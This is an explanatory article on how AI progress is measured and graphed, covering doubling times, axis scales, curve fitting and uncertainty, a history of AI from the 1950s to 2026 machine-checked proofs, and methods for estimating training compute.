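# Long-run trends in AI progress and how they are shown to the public

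## What a trend in AI capability is and how a graph shows it

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do, as far as this can be inferred from its performance on tasks. A trend in AI capability is the change in some measure of capability from older systems to newer ones, usually drawn as a graph with the date along the bottom and the measure up the side. Much of the public discussion of AI progress relies on a handful of these graphs. They plot the computing power used to make a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system), its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), the length of the tasks it can finish, or an index that combines many benchmarks.

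Length is measured in metres and mass in kilograms, but capability has no unit of its own. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, compares capability to skill at football. Zinedine Zidane was better than the average professional, who is better than a child in the playground, but there is no scale for measuring the two gaps. A stopwatch can measure how fast a player runs, but skill at football does not rise in proportion to running speed. Similarly, a pupil who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores four, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better.

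The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that systems do very well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder. Any single measure of AI capability therefore depends on which tasks it includes.

People plot stand-ins for capability, and these are easily mistaken for capability itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a series in which the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and concludes that AI systems are "becoming over three times more capable each year". Doubling at that rate does mean that task length more than triples each year, but applying the figure to capability assumes that capability grows in proportion to task length.

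### Inputs and outputs, best and average

Some stand-ins for capability measure the inputs to a model, mainly training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), the amount of training data, and the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), since 2010 training compute has doubled about every six months, training data every nine to ten months, and the number of parameters every year. Others measure outputs, which are the finished model's test results, the tasks it completes, and the amount of work it does.

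Inputs such as compute are easy to plot. Compute is a count, so it has a true zero, and it has no maximum, unlike a test score, which is capped at 100%. But it does not measure capability directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, yet it still treats anything from a plateau in capability to rapid acceleration as plausible.

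The slope of a trend line also depends on which models are included. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that training compute for all "notable" models (highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used ones) grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, defined there as those among the ten largest to date when released, it grew 5.3-fold a year. Among language models, the broader group grew faster, with compute for notable models rising 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 and compute for the ten largest rising only about fivefold a year after mid-2020. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field, which let the broad group grow faster than the frontier could. Using the 9.5-fold rate to project frontier compute would overstate growth by nearly a factor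 of two for each year of extrapolation.

### Doubling time and yearly growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time is then constant, and one number describes the whole curve. If the doubling time is T months, a year contains 12/T doublings, so the quantity multiplies each year by

2^(12/T).

With a doubling time T of 20 months, a quantity grows by a factor of 2^0.6 each year, or roughly 50%. With a T of 6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^2, or 4, each year. It is easy to underestimate this difference. Over ten years, the 20-month doubling time gives six doublings, a 64-fold increase, while the 6-month doubling time gives 20 doublings, an increase of about a million-fold.

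Both rates have rough counterparts in the history of AI. Our World in Data estimates that training compute doubled about every two years between 1950 and 2010 (a yearly factor of 1.4) and has doubled about every six months since. A yearly factor g can be converted back to a doubling time of 12/log₂(g) months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, which is a doubling about every 5.2 months.

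One small trap is the percentage. A quantity that quadruples has grown by 300%, because the original amount does not count as growth.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal multiples on a logarithmic one. For example, if an invented series starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, each doubling takes up one centimetre on a logarithmic graph ten centimetres tall.

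| Year | Value | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
| 4 | 16 | 0.2 cm | 4 cm |
| 6 | 64 | 0.6 cm | 6 cm |
| 8 | 256 | 2.5 cm | 8 cm |
| 9 | 512 | 5 cm | 9 cm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

The linear version looks like years of almost no growth followed by an explosion. If readers see a take-off once the curve reaches an eighth of the graph's height, they will see it in year 7. If the series continues to year 20 and is redrawn at the same height, the take-off moves to year 17, and the value for year 10 shrinks to a tenth of a millimetre. If the series stops at year 6, the take-off comes in year 3. It always comes three doublings before the end of the series because the final value sets the scale, even though growth is the same every year. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene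 and Predicting Its Future*, makes the same point about graphs of world population, where the apparently sudden turn looks gradual when that stretch of the graph is magnified.

On the logarithmic axis the series is a straight line, and its slope shows the growth rate. This axis is better for seeing whether the growth rate has changed, since any change appears as a bend. But it hides how large the latest increase is in absolute terms. Between years 9 and 10 the series gains 512 units, more than in all nine earlier years together, yet that step is exactly as tall as the one from 1 to 2. The axis also makes shortfalls look small. If the last value were 900 instead of 1,024, the point would sit about two millimetres below the line, although the missing 124 units nearly equal the whole growth of the first seven years. Experiments can test how well people read either axis.

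### Exponential, faster than exponential, or S-shaped

Some quantities grow faster than exponentially. Their growth rate rises over time, so their doubling time shrinks and the line bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. The standard example is hyperbolic growth, 1/(a − kt), where t is time and a and k are constants. In an illustration by Nielsen, the doubling time falls from 540 years in the year 1000 to 490 years in 1100 and 40 years in 2000. A single doubling time quoted for such a curve is therefore correct only for one date. A hyperbola also reaches infinity at a finite date (t = a/k), so any real quantity must stop following it before then.

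An S-curve starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In its simplest form, the growth rate falls linearly as the quantity rises, reaching zero at the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only a tenth below its initial value, a drop that is almost invisible in noisy data. At half the ceiling, the curve passes its inflection point, after which each period adds less than the one before.

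This makes it hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential until the slowdown is well advanced, and researchers currently dispute which of the two fits AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that models' time horizons were growing exponentially. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model has an even chance of success, according to a fitted curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, and the curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025, had already passed. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

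That comparison of the two curves is weaker than it looks. METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, but Ge and colleagues fitted the time horizon itself, so errors on the few longest values outweigh all the others, much as the most recent years dominate a graph with a linear scale. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers rather than the exponential's two, which gives it more freedom to fit the data. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and acknowledge that the data alone cannot exclude either shape.

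More interestingly, they argue that several S-curves together can look like one exponential. If overall capability is the product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve, then growth continues as long as a new technology takes off while an old one flattens. They prove this for a simplified case with evenly spaced inflection points. The product rises exponentially at first, keeps rising at a falling rate until the last inflection point, and then levels off. On this view, gains from language models themselves flattened and training models to reason step by step took over, so further growth needs further breakthroughs.

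Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), accepts that every exponential trend must end. The airspeed record, for example, climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But he disputes that a trend will end just when someone happens to analyse it. The next model released after the analysis by Ge and colleagues departed from their fitted curve.

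Alexander suggests that the way to foresee a slowdown is to understand the process behind the trend, as one can with an epidemic. Even that may not be enough. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a standard kind of epidemic model, extended to include lockdown, to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched past cases well, but its 95% range for future cases ran from a curve that flattened out to one that kept growing exponentially. Under the model, the existing lockdown had a 26% chance of producing a peak at all. Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and the peak came around 18 April. The uncertainty persisted when Castro and colleagues replaced the real figures with error-free artificial data, so better records would not have removed it. AI forecasters have no equation as good as the ones epidemiologists start from.

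### Confidence intervals

Estimates from limited data are uncertain, and researchers usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, if repeated many times with new data, would produce ranges containing the true value 90% of the time. More data, or data covering a longer period, normally narrows the interval.

Epoch AI estimates a growth factor of 4.1 a year for notable models, with a narrow 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6 because the estimate uses more than fourteen years of models. For roughly the last two years of the same data, the estimate was 4.4, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. This corresponds to doubling times from about 20 months to three and a half months. The data from those two years are consistent with no change in the trend, a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration. Headlines about a recent change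 in a trend are often based on periods of about this length.

The interval can also be wide because there are too few suitable tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR more than doubled its stock of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

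An uncertainty interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, which the published intervals include. The choice of curve linking task length to success is another source of error.

### Where "twice as much" has a meaning

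An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The usual terms for this distinction come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) separates ordinal scales, which give only an order, from interval scales, on which differences have meaning, and ratio scales, which have a true zero and so allow "twice as much". Celsius is an interval scale, while kilograms, minutes and counts of arithmetic operations are ratio scales. Statisticians still argue over how strictly to apply the categories, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to letting them dictate the choice of analysis, but the basic distinction is enough for reading graphs of AI progress.

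Epoch AI's capability index condenses many benchmark results into one number per model. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This puts GPT-5 20 points ahead but doesn't make it 15% more capable, because the ratio depends on where zero is placed. Epoch AI calls the absolute values meaningless and intends only differences to count, so a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index therefore has no doubling time, and it would be a mistake to plot it on a logarithmic axis, which Stevens reserved for ratio scales.

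When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The same models can therefore form a straight line on a graph of the index and an exponential curve on a graph of the time horizon, without the graphs contradicting each other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that even the equal steps of the index come from a statistical assumption, so the data establish little more than a ranking.

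Minutes are a ratio scale, so a time horizon of ten hours is twice as long as one of five, but that does not necessarily mean twice the capability. The essay gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, as 719. If capability rose in proportion to those minutes, this one version update would have added more capability than all previous progress in AI.

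## The historical record: AI from the 1950s to 2026

Before the 1990s, researchers rarely gave different AI systems the same test in the same form, so there is little comparable data to plot. The evidence of progress from those decades is mostly a chronology of what machines could do and how they did it.

### Search, rules and the first learning machines

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built Theseus, a mechanical mouse that found its way through a small maze with movable walls. On its first run the mouse searched by trial and error, and telephone relays under the floor stored the direction in which it last left each square. On the second run it followed the stored directions straight to the goal. If Shannon moved a wall, the mouse searched again and overwrote the old directions, so it could learn only one maze at a time, and it could not learn anything other than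 mazes.

According to *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025), the Logic Theorist of 1956 is generally considered the first AI program. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote it to prove theorems in symbolic logic, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It worked backwards from the theorem it was given, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which that theorem would follow in one step, then trying to prove whatever was still missing. It used rules of thumb to avoid trying every path.

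That summer John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon held a workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence", a term McCarthy had coined for the grant proposal. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term from the start, one that grouped diverse problems together for funders and distanced the work from the rival field of cybernetics. The field had two technical camps from the outset. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) distinguishes researchers such as Newell and Simon, who tried to reproduce reasoning with symbols, from others such as Frank Rosenblatt, who studied networks of simple artificial nerve cells.

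Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958) learned from examples. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and a constant, and output "yes" if the total was above zero. After each wrong answer, it adjusted the weights to move the total towards the correct answer. It learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right without anyone writing a rule for the difference. According to a 1958 news story recounted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *A timeline of artificial intelligence (AI), 1940s to today* (2024), the US Navy expected this line of work to lead to conscious machines.

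A single layer of this kind cannot compute some simple functions, a limit that Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed in 1969. Suppose it should output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both off, the output must be "no", so b ≤ 0. With one on, it must be "yes", so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The perceptron then wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on, so no choice of weights works. Extra layers solve this problem, but researchers had no practical method in general use for training them.

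Meanwhile, symbolic programs grew more impressive. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) held typed conversations by matching keywords and turning the user's sentences back into questions. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (around 1970) followed English commands to move simulated blocks and answered questions about what it had done. Neither approach worked far beyond the narrow setting it was built for. A search with ten options at each step has 100,000 paths after five steps and ten billion after ten, so methods that could handle a table of blocks failed on larger problems.

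### Winters and expert systems

Bender traces the first large cuts to AI funding to two official reviews, the ALPAC report on machine translation in the United States (1966) and the Lighthill report in Britain (1973). Both found great enthusiasm but weak results. Researchers call periods of reduced funding like these AI winters.

Funding returned with expert systems, which replaced general reasoning with a large stock of knowledge about one subject. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into if-then rules. Mycin, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, outside specialists judged 65% of its recommendations for meningitis patients acceptable, a higher share than for any of the Stanford physicians in the comparison. Mycin never entered routine use, but the Digital Equipment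 Corporation used another expert system, XCON, from 1980 to work out which components each computer order needed. XCON needed new rules for every new product, and expert systems failed abruptly outside their subject. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, and a second AI winter began.

An AI winter is a fall in funding and reputation, but capability does not necessarily fall too. Bender notes that research on practical tasks such as speech and text processing continued through the winters, often without the label "AI". Some of the most consequential work in this chronology dates from the second winter.

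### Learning from data

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the missing method for training networks with several layers. It works backwards through the network from the error in the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter that error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. By the late 1990s banks were using networks trained this way to read handwritten amounts on cheques. Around 1990 an IBM group working on translation dropped hand-written grammar. It instead used the Canadian parliament's bilingual records to estimate how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one.

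The most famous AI milestone of the decade came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess, and it relied little on machine learning. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

Many histories treat a 2012 result in ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, as the turning point. A network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton failed to include the right category in its five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network was much larger than most earlier ones. It was trained by backpropagation on over a million labelled photographs, using graphics processors built for video games. Machines could now recognise ordinary objects in photographs without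 a programmer specifying which edges or textures to look for.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined learning with search. Go has far too many positions for Deep Blue's approach, so AlphaGo used one network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. The search then had to examine only a small number of lines. The networks were trained first on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016, and a successor in 2017 learned without any human games.

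In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. It processes all the words of a passage in parallel and calculates how much weight each word should give every other. This made it practical to train very large models on the simple task of predicting the next word or word fragment, using much of the text on the internet. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise or write simple code after seeing a few examples in its input, with no retraining. ChatGPT, released in 2022, was further trained on human judgements of which answers were better. It gave the public a system that could attempt almost any task described in words.

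Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct final answers to problems with checkable solutions, and the models do better when given more time. Agents put such a model in a loop where it runs a command or a search, reads the result and chooses the next step. By July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

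### Machine proofs in 2026

The following year's mathematical results were far more significant. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations describing fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", as the result shows. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude models.

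The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). One of OpenAI's October papers excluded an eighth of the strip on each side. Six weeks later, Alpöge proved the hypothesis by excluding everything except the centre line.

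Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for Lean's core, called the kernel, to confirm mechanically that each follows from the axioms. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files, replaying them through the kernel, and checking the 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend with a second, independently written kernel. These checks found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community did so within a day.

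Writing formal proofs had been slow, specialised work. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* (2026) reports that in September a group of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and that by November the same job took 30 hours. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It found a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformation but not under smooth maps. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and that the Lean proof establishes one. The papers also contain a second argument, which builds on tools that the mathematician Morrison helped to invent (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). She has invited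 others to formalise it with their own AI systems.

### Turning milestones into a count

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) tried to measure the rate of progress by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then recording when the most-mentioned ones were resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The recent annual rate is at least 70 times the earlier average.

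djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching where nobody has looked. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release, though the two samples overlap.

This is much better evidence than a timeline, because the list of problems comes from mathematicians' own papers and the unsolved ones stay on it. However, the count treats all problems as equal, and frequency of mention measures fame rather than difficulty or importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) offers a different list, made by having language models compare problems in pairs and pick the one that mattered more. Leech and colleagues report that the October release covered 90 of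 those 500. The mention count seems safer, since the ProofAtlas list relies on AI models to judge the importance of problems that AI models then solve.

A harder difficulty is that the meaning of "solved" may have changed partway through the series. Until recently, a solution was normally a paper that specialists could read and absorb. Alpöge released no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide to the argument is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem joins mathematical knowledge only after people have criticised and digested it, and that mass-produced proofs use up the attention this requires. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use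 for any of the October results but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. The possible change in meaning is a serious objection to using the count to measure how fast mathematics is advancing. It matters much less when the count is used to measure what AI systems can do, since the capability being measured is finding a correct proof.

Even then, the count covers the field where a machine can check its own work most completely. A seventyfold rise there does not carry over to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

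### Failures, and tasks that stop counting

Hindsight influences what histories of AI include. They cover the perceptron because neural networks eventually succeeded; otherwise, it would get only a brief mention alongside expert systems. They often omit large projects that led to little, such as Japan's Fifth Generation programme, which spent the decade from 1982 on computers designed for logical inference, and Cyc, which began encoding common sense by hand in 1984. Leaving out such projects makes progress look more direct than it was and new approaches look more likely to succeed than they are.

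The same selective reporting happens on a scale of weeks. When OpenAI published ten new proofs in the summer of 2026, at less than $2,000 each, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For the October release, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues, and produced 372 results. That is a rate of about 9%, well below the 45% from an earlier announcement. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the rate of complete success was about 6%. This is still extraordinary for problems of this kind at roughly three hours of computing each, but a reader who saw only the successes could not have worked out the success rate.

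Dates can mislead too. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,000 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and tracks which remain open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed status from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some of those solutions were years old and had only just been found. A graph of status changes would therefore overstate how many problems were solved in that period.

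A different bias, known as the AI effect, makes progress look smaller. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence: early researchers tied it to particular abilities, and the standard changed as systems acquired them. Chess is the usual example, and route planning and reading handwriting are others.

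This is partly moving the goalposts and partly learning. Many people had expected that a machine would need something like general reasoning to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue showed that it did not, so it was reasonable to give chess less weight as an indicator. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) quotes a mathematician who compared the Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's match. The two are comparable in the shock they caused, but the systems behind them differ. Deep Blue's chips were useless for anything but chess, whereas OpenAI's October results spanned seventeen branches of mathematics and mostly came from one model following one procedure.

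### One history or several

The history of AI since the 1950s is usually told as a long lead-up followed by a revolution. Jakob Nielsen's *The 80-Year History of AI* (2026) follows this pattern, describing slow progress and many disappointments while computing power grew. Writers disagree about when the revolution began. Many put it in 2012, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, dates the start of the present boom to achievements of the 1990s such as Deep Blue.

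*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) divides the history by the answers the field has given to one question: what kind of thing is intelligence, such that a machine could have it? Applied to the chronology above, this puts the breaks where the answer changes, for example from manipulating symbols to possessing expert knowledge, then to learning from examples. The ideas of the early decades then count as answers in their own right, some of them wrong, rather than as a preamble. The year 2012 no longer stands out, because the ImageNet network was based on much the same answer as the perceptron.

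Franco and colleagues also argue that as systems learned more, people's contribution moved rather than shrank, mostly to places that measurements miss. The proofs of 2026 are a good test of this claim. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to the reporting that Torres collects, while the Riemann proof took Alpöge months of repeated, expert guidance. A count of problems solved with AI would include both. The Riemann proof fits the claim well, but the OpenAI results fit it poorly unless one includes the people who built and trained the model.

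They are more interested in whether the recent speed-up came from a new kind of method or simply from more resources, and they think benchmark curves cannot show which. The chronology suggests a mixture. The 2012 result came largely from using an old method with more data and faster chips, just as training compute began to grow much faster. The transformer and the training of models to reason look more like new kinds of method, though neither would have achieved much on the computers of 1990.

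Bender raises a more basic objection than the choice of periods, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The term covers systems that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend products, play chess, transcribe speech and generate text. In her view, these are separate systems built for different purposes, even where they share components, and the common name creates the illusion of a single technology gaining new abilities. If she is right, a line from Theseus through Deep Blue to ChatGPT connects different technologies and does not show the growth of any one of them.

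*AI as IA* (2025) observes that since "AI" became a buzzword around 2010, its meaning has broadened towards a mixed collection of methods, including logic programming and control engineering. Work that researchers avoided calling AI during the second winter, such as statistical translation, now appears on AI timelines. The AI effect removes entries from the record and this broadening adds them, so the set of developments being dated keeps changing.

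Bender's argument seems correct for the first sixty years of the chronology. XCON was not an improved version of ELIZA, and AlphaGo was not an improved version of the network that won ImageNet. The argument is less convincing for language models since about 2020. A single trained model now translates, writes code, answers questions about photographs and proves theorems, tasks that used to need separate systems, and its successors do the same tasks better. "AI" is still not a single technology, because protein prediction and product recommendation still largely use separate systems. But a graph of successive general-purpose language models at least tracks one kind of system, and most graphs in current use, apart from those of training compute, begin with such models.

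## Compiled data on inputs: computing power, cost and efficiency

Training compute has the longest record of any AI trend, going back to the 1950s. Many developers never published how much compute they used, and some leading companies now keep it secret, but researchers can often estimate it from a model's design or the hardware used to train it.

### Estimating training compute

One method counts operations. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. When a transformer processes one token (a word or word fragment), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations. In training, backpropagation adds about twice that amount, or 4N. With D training tokens, the total compute C is

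C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the calculation for those models includes only the active parameters.

The other main method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. OpenAI did not publish these details for GPT-4, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Over 95 days (8.2 million seconds) at 33% utilisation, the total is

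25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × (8.2 × 10⁶) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

or nearly 70 times the figure for GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%. That range alone would put GPT-4 anywhere from 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because doing so avoids this guess.

The two methods can agree closely. The notes to OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* use both to estimate the training compute of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Counting operations gives a total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷, and calculating from the five to six days that two graphics processors ran gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations.

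When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute similar models needed to score as well. It warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark performance depends on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes Epoch AI's confidence grades for its estimates. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative, so the calculation above is much less certain than it looks.

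Random errors of this size have little effect on a long trend, because the series spans more than twenty powers of ten. Errors that change over time matter more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute trend for the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, or fivefold a year. If the newest estimates were all ten times too high, the true rise would be 1,000-fold, or about 3.3-fold a year.

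Secrecy makes this kind of error more likely. In December 2026 Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database and found that about half had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on Epoch AI's capability index. A company can be missing from the top of the chart because it used less compute or because nobody has a good estimate.

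The unit has also changed somewhat. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, though the 8-bit operation is less precise and uses far fewer resources. Developers have moved towards lower precision, so part of the growth in operations comes from simpler ones.

### One trend or three eras

The AlexNet calculation comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew 300,000-fold over that period, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI picked 15 systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute.

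A later addendum extended the series back to 1959. Before 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about that often. The AI winters barely affected this series.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled a much larger sample of 123 systems. They chose mainly systems that had advanced the state of the art and were also highly cited, historically important or in notable use. For systems from 2020 onwards, too recent for citations to mean much, they relied on their own judgement. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute and described three eras:

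| Era | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | about 21 months | 17–29 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | about 6 months | 4–9 months |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | about 10 months | 8–17 months |

The last two eras overlap. Sevilla and colleagues argue that around the end of 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a few large companies started training models with about 100 or more times as much compute as ordinary ones. The compute used for other models continued to follow the earlier trend.

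This step explains most of the disagreement with OpenAI. Doubling every six months for five years gives growth of about 1,000-fold, but OpenAI's series rose 300,000-fold over roughly that period. The remaining factor of 300 is within the range of 100-fold to 1,000-fold that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for the step. OpenAI had drawn one line from AlexNet, below the step, to AlphaGo Zero, above it, and so counted a single jump as part of the growth rate. In a 2021 analysis, Lyzhov made the opposite mistake by starting above the step. Because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, Lyzhov concluded that doubling now took more than two years.

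The first boundary between eras is fairly secure. Starting the deep learning era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time for all models from 5.6 months to 5.7. The slope changes at the boundary, but there is no sudden jump at either date, and the earlier slope is estimated from 19 systems spread over 58 years.

The evidence for the third era is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues first decided by eye which models belonged to it, then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced their selection. As a single group, the models of 2016–2022 have a doubling time of 6.7 months. Splitting them gives 5.9 months for ordinary models and 10.7 for large ones. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the split, and without it there would be two eras instead of three.

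### Recent growth in compute, cost and chips

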